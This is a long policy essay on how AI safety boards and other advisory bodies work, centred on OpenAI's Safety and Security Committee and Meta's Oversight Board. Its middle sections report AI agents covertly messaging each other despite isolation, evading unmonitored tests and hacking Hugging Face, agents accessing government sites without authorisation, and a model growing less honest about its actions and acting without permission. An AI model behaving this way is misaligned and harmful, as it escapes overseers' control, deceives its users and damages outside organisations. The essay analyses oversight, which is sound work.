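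People outside a board learn what it thinks from its published reports, and the reports that put the most pressure on companies contained surprisingly little that an attacker could use. The findings of "inadequate security culture" and that Huawei's plan for improvement inspired no confidence are damaging when customers read them, but they don't help a hacker. A company that refuses on security grounds to publish anything from its board should therefore have to identify the passages it considers a risk.

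Publicity can also do harm before anyone publishes a method. When the biosecurity board asked for cuts to two unpublished papers in 2011, it publicly revealed that they contained something worth hiding. A board can avoid some of this harm by reporting flaws after they are fixed, as the Huawei board did with the fixed-line flaws, though in formal models of disclosure the timing is harder to decide than this suggests.

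### Members with interests of their own

All the boards had conflicts of interest, but the obvious ones caused less trouble than one might expect. The deputy chair of the Huawei oversight board openly worked for Huawei. Adkins could recuse herself from one inquiry, although her board then lost a senior security engineer who understood cloud systems better than most officials do.

Recusal is harder when a conflict covers the board's whole subject. The chief executives on the Homeland Security AI board could not sensibly leave the room whenever the discussion turned to AI companies. A board's host can have a conflict too. The NIH had funded the flu research, and Homeland Security helped to defend the agencies that SolarWinds exposed. Requiring members to declare their shareholdings would have caught neither problem. The Huawei board had a partial remedy, because outside auditors checked each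 year whether the company was interfering with the centre. None of the other five boards seems to have commissioned a regular audit of its independence.

### How easily a host can end a board

Google ended its council with a one-paragraph statement, and Homeland Security emptied two boards with one memo. Axon ignored its promise to consult its board, and most of the members left without having to be dismissed. Axon then designed a replacement with an executive in charge.

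The cyber board's members had seen the danger of relying on an executive order. In 2023 the department asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. The transport board that served as its model can't force airlines or regulators to follow its recommendations either, but it has a statute, its own budget and subpoena power, and a new president can't close it with a memo. A company can give a board some of the same protection through a contract and money held in trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board.

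A board that its host can easily close may also soften its advice to survive. The record contains no clear example, though members who held back a criticism would have little reason to write that down. Axon's board stayed for four years and accepted several refusals before the dispute over the drone. Its members could reasonably argue that they did more good by staying than they would have by leaving over the first refusal.

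### What six boards cannot prove

Each of these boards may have decided what its host did next, or may only have supplied good arguments for something that would have happened anyway. Axon gave up face recognition in 2019, but civil liberties groups were campaigning against it at the time, and several large technology companies also paused sales to police. Microsoft had announced a security programme five months before the critical report came out. Britain removed Huawei after American sanctions.

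The sample is also unrepresentative, because boards become case histories when they publish a lot or collapse in public. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's AETHER Committee has quietly stopped a dozen bad products or none. Larger sets of recommendations, with a record of which ones the recipients carried out, are better evidence of how often advice works. A single memo ended both Homeland Security boards, so they are closer to one example than two of how a board ends. None of the six boards had to decide whether a frontier model was safe to release on a date that management had already picked.

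It is even harder to tell from these cases whether the advice was right. Because nobody ran the pilot, we don't know whether the majority on Axon's board kept a dangerous weapon from badly run police forces, or whether the four who lost the vote were right that a small trial would have saved lives.

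## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a board that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does have to make that decision, and unlike the six advisory boards, it can refuse. According to its chair, it had formally asked for a delay twice by May 2026. But the committee has published almost nothing itself, so outsiders have to piece together its record from company announcements, two pages of a trial transcript and the work of watchdog groups that mostly dislike how OpenAI restructured. As a result, the public knows much less about how the SSC has used its power than it does about Axon's board, which had far less power.

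### From a panel of insiders to an independent committee

OpenAI formed the committee on 28 May 2024, and at first it could only make recommendations. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, security, safety systems and alignment science also sat on it. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and advise the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

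OpenAI badly needed to reassure people at the time. It had just started training its next frontier model, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling future AI systems, had resigned that month, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind". The new committee offered little reassurance because everyone on it was an OpenAI insider, including Altman, who would have been judging the safety of products he was also responsible for selling. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concerns that the committee would provide little or no independent oversight.

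In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that, as a result of the 90-day review, the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who had joined in August, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

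The announcement gave the committee this authority "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat, so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. In February 2025 OpenAI described the authority as the committee's own. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware then prevented it from quietly withdrawing that authority. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". California's memorandum names only two people, Bonta and Kolter, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

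Kolter reads the committee's job broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, not just existential risks. The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. The committee had only four members at the time to cover this range of issues.

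### The five members and the expertise they lack

Unless someone has left without an announcement, the committee has had five members since September 2026.

| Member | Background | Joined the committee | Also a director of the corporation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | May 2024 | Yes |
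| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | May 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general, former director of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback | September 2026 | No |

The committee is technically strong compared with most corporate boards. Kolter has researched how attackers get around the safety training of language models, so he probably knows to ask whether testers only replayed old attacks. Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, which does much of America's hacking, and can judge what a foreign intelligence service might do with a stolen model.

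Christiano is the most surprising appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while stressing that these numbers are subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed or criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took these problems. He also wants the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is hard to apply to the committee because it works almost entirely in private.

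Nobody on the committee is known for work in biology, although OpenAI treats help with biological weapons as one of the main dangers of its models. The Foundation's board includes a physician, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, but OpenAI has not announced her as a member of the SSC. The committee also has no ethicist, no clinician who could judge whether a chatbot is harming vulnerable users, and nobody who runs a hospital or a power grid. The members can call in outside experts, but they first have to realise that they need them.

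### How a model reaches the committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees leadership's decision.

In the invented case, the advisory group might have recommended that a human confirm every command, and management might have rejected the advice because it would slow customers down. The SSC could then have overruled management, provided somebody told it about the disagreement. The leaders who had just rejected the safeguard would brief the directors on the model's safety, and they would naturally defend their decision. The committee could also hear of the dispute from OpenAI's safety and security staff, since the 2024 arrangements give it regular contact with them. How well this works depends on whether staff feel free to contradict their managers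 in front of directors. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee about this in October 2026.

Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A committee that reviewed Critical models only when management proposed a release would therefore be too late under OpenAI's own rules.

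### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a largely commercial business. Testifying in May 2026, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and a delay followed. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

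Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company blog post because a witness who lies in court risks prosecution. Still, Kolter was describing his own committee, in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that the nonprofit had real control over the business.

The public doesn't know which two models the committee delayed, why, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them in the meantime. The committee may have held back a minor product for three days or a flagship for two months. Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging but notes how little detail it gives. Even a list of dates and durations would help, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use one.

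The absence of pushback has two plausible explanations. Management may accept, as intended, that the committee makes the final decision. Or the committee may never have asked for anything harmful enough to the business for management to object. A dispute over a delay that lost OpenAI a large customer or let a rival release first would be much more informative, but none has become public.

The committee's informal delays may matter more than its formal ones. If a director asks for data that management doesn't have, somebody must run another test, which delays the release without a vote. The committee can do this often without confronting management. Outsiders can't count these delays because there is no formal decision, so even a complete list of formal halts would understate what the committee does.

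### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's researchers later found that on 12 May, the day Kolter testified, the company's AI agents began exchanging messages through an internal message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another in separate test environments. Two months later, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had access to the models involved, so the power to halt releases was of little use, and the incident tested whether the committee could oversee development.

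#### The warnings

OpenAI missed or misjudged several chances to stop the agents, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. One of its teams noticed the messages in May but did not understand them. On 27 June the staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

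The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI did not notice the attack, and later acknowledged that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

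#### Where the committee was

On 21 July OpenAI also said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. That is the only role OpenAI is known to have given the committee in the affair. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told its members about the messages in May, the advice of 27 June or the crash on 4 July, and Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know.

Part-time directors could not fairly be expected to make the decision of 27 June themselves. Engineers had to decide quickly, and they had no idea that an attack on another company would follow. But the committee oversees the company's safety practices, so it could have required rules in advance. One rule could have barred any evaluation of hacking ability from running with its monitors off. Another could have required someone outside the team to agree before restarting an evaluation that had escaped its limits. The second rule would have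 forced somebody to explain on 7 July why it was safe to continue. Management failed seriously if it ignored a request from the committee for such rules, but the committee is partly responsible if it never made one.

This makes the SSC an awkward choice to oversee the investigation. An obvious question was whether the directors had received the warnings they needed, and they had an interest in the answer. Leaving management to investigate itself would have been worse. OpenAI reduced the problem by letting in two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a brief independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not the directors' part in the incident. Christiano had not yet joined the committee during the incident, so he is better placed than the other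 four members to ask about the directors' part.

#### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including some training for its forthcoming model Astra, and kept larger runs on hold for longer. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had then slowed Astra for a separate reason, concern about the model's hacking ability, and had told the White House about the delay. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

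The extra monitoring under the new controls added about 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress, meanwhile, were demanding urgent action to establish what had happened.

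On 28 August, two days after its technical report came out, OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run under new security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The SSC oversees major releases, so it presumably reviewed this one. The decision to allow it was the most consequential the committee had faced, and came about six weeks after the company admitted losing control of other models in testing. The committee does not appear to have published its reasons for allowing the release, or any findings of its own about the incident.

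### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to launch in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a model customers would have paid for.

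Reports differ on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of later models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release it. Cancellation looks like the better description, because the next flagship customers got was GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

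As far as the public record shows, management made this decision. Researchers raised the concerns, Jain explained them, and press accounts attribute the choice to "OpenAI". Beaumont's report for the Associated Press doesn't mention the SSC. The committee may have seen the test results and asked difficult questions, or management may have dropped the model because it expected the committee to refuse. Either would fit Kolter's description of delays that never needed a formal request, but there is no direct evidence for either, so GPT-6.1 Astra shouldn't be counted as a halt by the committee.

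The timing gave management other reasons to be careful. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. California was investigating the company, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The day after the announcement, OpenAI's president was due at the White House for the meeting at which six companies signed their accord. It would have been an especially bad month to launch a model that deceived its users. Management's restraint is good news, but it doesn't show what the SSC would do if management wanted to go ahead with a release.

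### The dispute over staff and independence

Not For Private Gain's main complaint is that the SSC lacks the people to do its job. Its members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires the Foundation has announced work on grants and general operations, and as of early September 2026 it had no chief executive.

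The group infers from this that the committee may have no dedicated staff. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on an absence of announcements. The corporation must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources under a services agreement that isn't public, and a few employees might be working for the committee without a public announcement. Their careers would depend on the company that the committee oversees. California's memorandum requires proper staffing for the nonprofit as a whole and sets no minimum for the committee, although the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard that watchdogs published around the restructuring's first anniversary, states that the memorandum requires proper staffing for the SSC.

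At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support by calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argues that this shows how the leadership really sees the nonprofit. It may show less than that, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff doing AI safety research, which an oversight committee isn't expected to do itself. Still, his description was odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the corporation on safety.

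#### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the corporation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September made it nine of eleven and met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the uproar over Hugging Face. That may be right about the timing, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone who had not recently given a numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of AI.

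The three members who also serve the corporation are still a majority on the SSC itself. OpenAI has a decent legal answer, since the corporation's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions, so a person with two seats has much the same duty in both on those questions. Directors with two seats must also take yearly training on their duties to each organisation. But the same director may approve a sales target that depends on an October launch, then review the evidence on whether that launch is safe later the same day. Ignoring the sales target during that review is hard, and it is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether the director has done so.

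Business ties are a separate problem. Not For Private Gain says six of the ten directors it examined have commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Of those six, only D'Angelo is known to be on the SSC. His company's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, and the *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Neither group has produced evidence that these interests affected a safety decision, though such evidence would be hard to find because the committee publishes so little.

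#### A safety framework that fell behind

The criticism of the Preparedness Framework is better supported. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 the current version was 17 months old. That version described OpenAI before the restructuring, so it didn't mention that OpenAI now consists of two organisations, or that the SSC can require safeguards under the agreements with the attorneys general.

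More seriously, the framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level. In August it announced that Astra might already have done so and that it would now update the framework. By the start of September it had designated Astra as Critical without publishing the update. OpenAI did have safeguards. It listed isolated test environments, tighter network access, extra monitoring and stronger protection against theft of the model. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised them under pressure, when the framework was meant to settle them in advance.

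This also reflects poorly on the committee, because OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. A committee with good staff support might have noticed during 2025 that the framework's section on Critical models was empty and that the models were improving fast.

OpenAI maintains that the framework remains the foundation of how it manages serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The pauses in the summer of 2026 partly support this, because the company held back training when Astra approached the Critical level. But in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. OpenAI disputed an earlier watchdog allegation, made in February, that another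 release had broken the same law.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. It cites a careers website for the count, so the number needs better support. If the count is right, the SSC lost some of the employees who might have told it about problems that management didn't report.

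### California goes to court

Attorney General Bonta, who had negotiated the SSC's powers, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. The suit names both the corporation and the Foundation, which is responsible for overseeing the corporation's safety.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state still has to prove these allegations.

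According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. A company may have good reasons to keep an incident from the public, such as giving another organisation time to repair its systems, but it has no similar reason to keep one from its own safety committee. OpenAI could say how many of the 80-plus incidents the SSC's members heard about, and when, without revealing how any of them happened.

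OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated and partly because OpenAI had spotted the problem early but failed to fix it properly. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that it had let outside evaluators begin work inside the company.

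Bonta relied on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he did not need to show that OpenAI had broken the agreements behind the SSC. The complaint's opening pages blame a culture of putting growth before safety and do not mention the committee. They quote a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", attributed to current and former employees, that also appears in Christiano's statement on joining the board. The state is therefore using a committee member's published view as evidence against the organisation he helps to oversee, which may lead other directors to put less in writing.

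The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting violations by the number of customers misled could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly for safety, wants a court to order changes in how the company works. Federal regulators are looking at similar questions. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

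OpenAI could answer many of the questions about the SSC without court involvement. The corporation's first annual report on its mission was due around late October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had published it by early December. The agreements don't require the report to describe the committee's work. The attorneys general can also question OpenAI's leaders in regular private meetings and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If the lawsuit continues, California may be able to demand the SSC's minutes, which should show whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

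## How often non-binding recommendations are carried out

If California obtains the SSC's minutes, its lawyers could count how many of the committee's requests OpenAI acted on, including those that never became formal delays. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that now. A few bodies in other fields publish such counts. The closest parallel is Meta's Oversight Board, which has advised the company since January 2021 and checks what the company does with the advice.

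### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but they directly affect very few people. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year. The Board tries to reach everyone else through recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, which Meta can refuse as long as it replies publicly within 60 days.

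The Board's own data team then follows up. Under the method set out in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, Meta gets full credit only if published information shows that it did the work. If Meta merely reports having done it, the recommendation goes into a separate category. The annual report gives these totals for 18 August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
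|---|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly carried out, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Declined, in 12 cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Left out of Meta's reply, or reframed | 26 | 8% |
| Total | 315 | 100% |

The Board reports that 74% of its 317 recommendations have been implemented, are in progress or, according to Meta, describe work it already does. (The same categories in the table total 77% of 315 recommendations, and the Board doesn't explain the difference.) The share drops to 49% without the unfinished work, to 34% if cases that rest on Meta's word are also excluded, and to 19% if only complete, proven implementation counts.

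The 19% figure is too harsh because it counts 89 recommendations that Meta was still working on, some of them new. Of the rest, Meta had provably finished 27% and at least partly finished 47%. There were also 15 more proven cases of complete implementation and 17 more of partial implementation than in the previous annual report.

The Oversight Board describes these results more loosely elsewhere. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless "implemented" includes work in progress. In September 2026, the Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), still gave a figure of 60%, apparently from an earlier count.

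By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The report's appendix gives Meta's level of commitment for each recommendation it discusses. One level, "assessing feasibility", commits the company to very little; Meta declined 12 recommendations after studying them.

#### When Meta calls a recommendation complete

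Meta's label "complete" also needs checking, because the same appendix lists eight transparency recommendations as complete, all of which Meta had committed to implementing only in part.

One of the eight concerned the Meta Content Library, a tool that lets researchers study public posts. The Board wanted it to be at least as good as CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. To show this, at least 75% of users in a representative survey should say they could reasonably continue their research with it. Meta's update describes new features and a public log of changes but gives no survey result. The Board had also asked Meta to let former CrowdTangle users into the library within three weeks of applying, and to supply a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked that recommendation complete as well.

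Meta may have good reasons for these choices, and the library may well have improved. But a reader who saw only the status column would think Meta had done what the Board asked. Refusals are also hard to identify from the column, because "no further updates" in Meta's public tracker, *Oversight Board recommendations*, can mean either that Meta won't do something or that it already does.

The Board can be slow to learn what an accepted recommendation has achieved. In 2023, after political violence in Brazil, it asked Meta to create a framework for judging the company's work on elections and to report the results publicly. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done this. The Board welcomed this in its five-year review, but said it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, after Meta had wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, the Oversight Board (2026)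 complained that the company still had no public metrics showing how well its election enforcement worked. Without them, outsiders could not check the work Meta had reported complete sixteen months earlier.

Partial compliance can still be useful. In September 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with following its advice to test community notes, which let users add context to posts, before expanding them in Latin America. The Board was still waiting for Meta's first report on how the company would decide which countries were too risky.

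### What the Board's members want AI companies to copy

Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up a similar body. They say it should have funding the company can't take back and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. It should judge the company against standards that management can't change for convenience, and publish its decisions with reasons. Some decisions should be binding and others advisory, but the company should have to respond publicly to both.

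Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been praised as innovative but criticized for operating in near-total secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and its trustees serve one-year terms. Because the trust chooses directors, it has less to publish than a board that rules on social media posts, but it could at least publish the agreement.

Yoshino and Lemos are recommending their own institution, but others have credited it with results. Even Evelyn Douek's largely critical *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) finds that the Board achieved meaningful independence and reforms at Meta. The harder problem for AI companies is that an AI security board may be unable to describe the attack it is worried about, whereas Meta's Board can usually describe a disputed post in full.

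The Board acknowledges in its five-year review that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" and that it relies on Meta to answer questions, accept recommendations and report their effects. Meta took on these obligations voluntarily, so the Board has only the powers that Meta chose to grant it. No other platform has taken on similar obligations.

The Board also depends on Meta for its long-term funding. Meta can't withdraw what it has already put into the Board's trust, but it can decline to add more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that the Board had enough money to operate through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut its funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years, and told members it might stop paying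 after 2028. A board that depends on its funder in this way has some reason to publish a flattering compliance figure, because it makes both of them look good.

### Crash investigators with fifty years of records

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can demand evidence but can't make anybody adopt its recommendations. It has issued more than 15,000 of them since 1967, and it says recipients have adopted around 80%.

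The NTSB publishes its recommendations and keeps a public record of what recipients do about them. NTSB staff grade the replies, so an airline or agency can't close a recommendation by declaring it complete. The staff may accept an alternative that serves the same purpose, which means the 80% includes some cases where the recipient did something other than what the NTSB asked.

Federal law gives the transport secretary 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The reply must say whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for what it will do and reasons for what it won't. Airlines, railways and manufacturers have no such duty, although the NTSB asks them to reply too.

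The total doesn't show how long adoption took. In 1969 two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and the NTSB began calling for technology that automatically stops a train when its crew fails to. Railways resisted the expense for decades. Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it in 2020, at a cost of more than $10 billion. A count of final outcomes would include this as a success. If an AI company replaces its main model every few months, advice adopted even two years late might concern a system that nobody uses any more.

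### Drug committees and the votes the FDA overrides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, then makes its own decision. These votes are much closer to an AI release decision than most of what Meta's Board does, because the committees review test evidence for a particular product that its maker wants to sell.

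*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with FDA actions, 262 (88%) matched. The FDA approved a new drug 97% of the time when a committee favoured approval (142 of 147), but withheld approval only 67% of the time when a committee voted against it (40 of 60).

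The 67% figure is more useful to anyone designing an AI board. A company that wants to release a model will nearly always follow advice to release it, so an advisory board's influence depends on what happens when it advises against release. Not all of the 20 approvals that followed negative votes overrode the committee's advice, since a manufacturer can return with better data, but some clearly did. In November 2020, one committee voted on whether to accept the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned.

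An earlier study found disagreement mostly in the other direction. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of recommendations from 2008 to 2015. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was stricter than its committee. The studies cover different years and sets of decisions, but part of the gap may also come from when each study recorded the FDA's response. If the FDA rejects a drug that its committee liked and approves it two years later, only a researcher who counts the first response will record a disagreement.

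The FDA also decides which products to send to a committee. Daval and colleagues found that committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An agency could improve its record of following advice by not asking for it when it expects to disagree. An AI company could do the same if its charter lets management choose what the board reviews.

### How an 80% rate can hide every important refusal

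Suppose the invented AI company's board makes 20 recommendations in a year. Sixteen, such as a fuller summary for directors or a named contact for testers who run out of time, would cost about $20,000 each. The other four would cost about $5 million each because they would delay a release or require a human to confirm every command. The company carries out the sixteen cheap ones and refuses the rest.

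The company can truthfully announce that it follows 80% of its board's recommendations after spending $320,000 of the $20.3 million that the board asked for, or less than 2%. A cheap measure sometimes prevents more harm than an expensive one. But if each expensive measure would have prevented five times as much harm as a cheap one, the company has obtained only 44% of the protection that the full set of recommendations would have provided.

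The next year, the directors are tired of being refused and make 19 cheap recommendations and one expensive one. The company again refuses only the expensive one, and its rate rises to 95%. It looks more cooperative only because the board asked for less. A board that kept pressing for expensive measures would look less successful by this rate.

The share of recommendations carried out depends partly on how the advice is divided up, even when nobody adjusts their behaviour. Meta's Oversight Board made 32 recommendations, about a tenth of its total, in a single opinion about cross-check, the system that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. A different drafter might have made the same points in ten recommendations, which would have changed the overall rate.

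It is also very hard to tell what the advice changed. After Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", the Board's data team looked at posts with more than 50,000 views and found that the daily number using the word was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Hassan Nasrallah, a few days before the second period began, which would probably have led many more people to use the word under any rules. Meta's new policy may still have mattered a good deal, since the word had led to more removals than any other, but comparing two periods can't separate the effects.

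### Tracking, deadlines and independent checks

The NTSB and Meta's Oversight Board both publish their recommendations, set a deadline for at least some replies, and judge for themselves whether the recipient did what they asked. These features seem to go with follow-through, and each could plausibly contribute to it. A public list lets journalists ask about old promises, a deadline makes a missing reply a visible breach, and an independent check prevents the recipient from being the only judge of whether it complied.

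The Board's early experience supports adding a written test of completion to recommendations. In 2021 it asked Meta to disclose information about its content enforcement during the pandemic, and Meta instead described its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. The Board had not said what would count as success. Many of its later recommendations end with a sentence stating when the Board will consider them implemented. With the survey test for the Content Library, for example, outsiders can at least see that Meta didn't report meeting it.

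This evidence is only a correlation across a handful of bodies. Organisations that are willing to take advice may also be more willing to accept deadlines and public tracking, which would explain the correlation. The NTSB has other advantages, since it usually makes its recommendations after people have died, and Congress can turn them into law. Its 80% and the Oversight Board's 34% also measure different things over very different periods, so they don't show that one body is more persuasive than the other. Still, the three features would take little to adopt, and a company would find it hard to justify refusing them.

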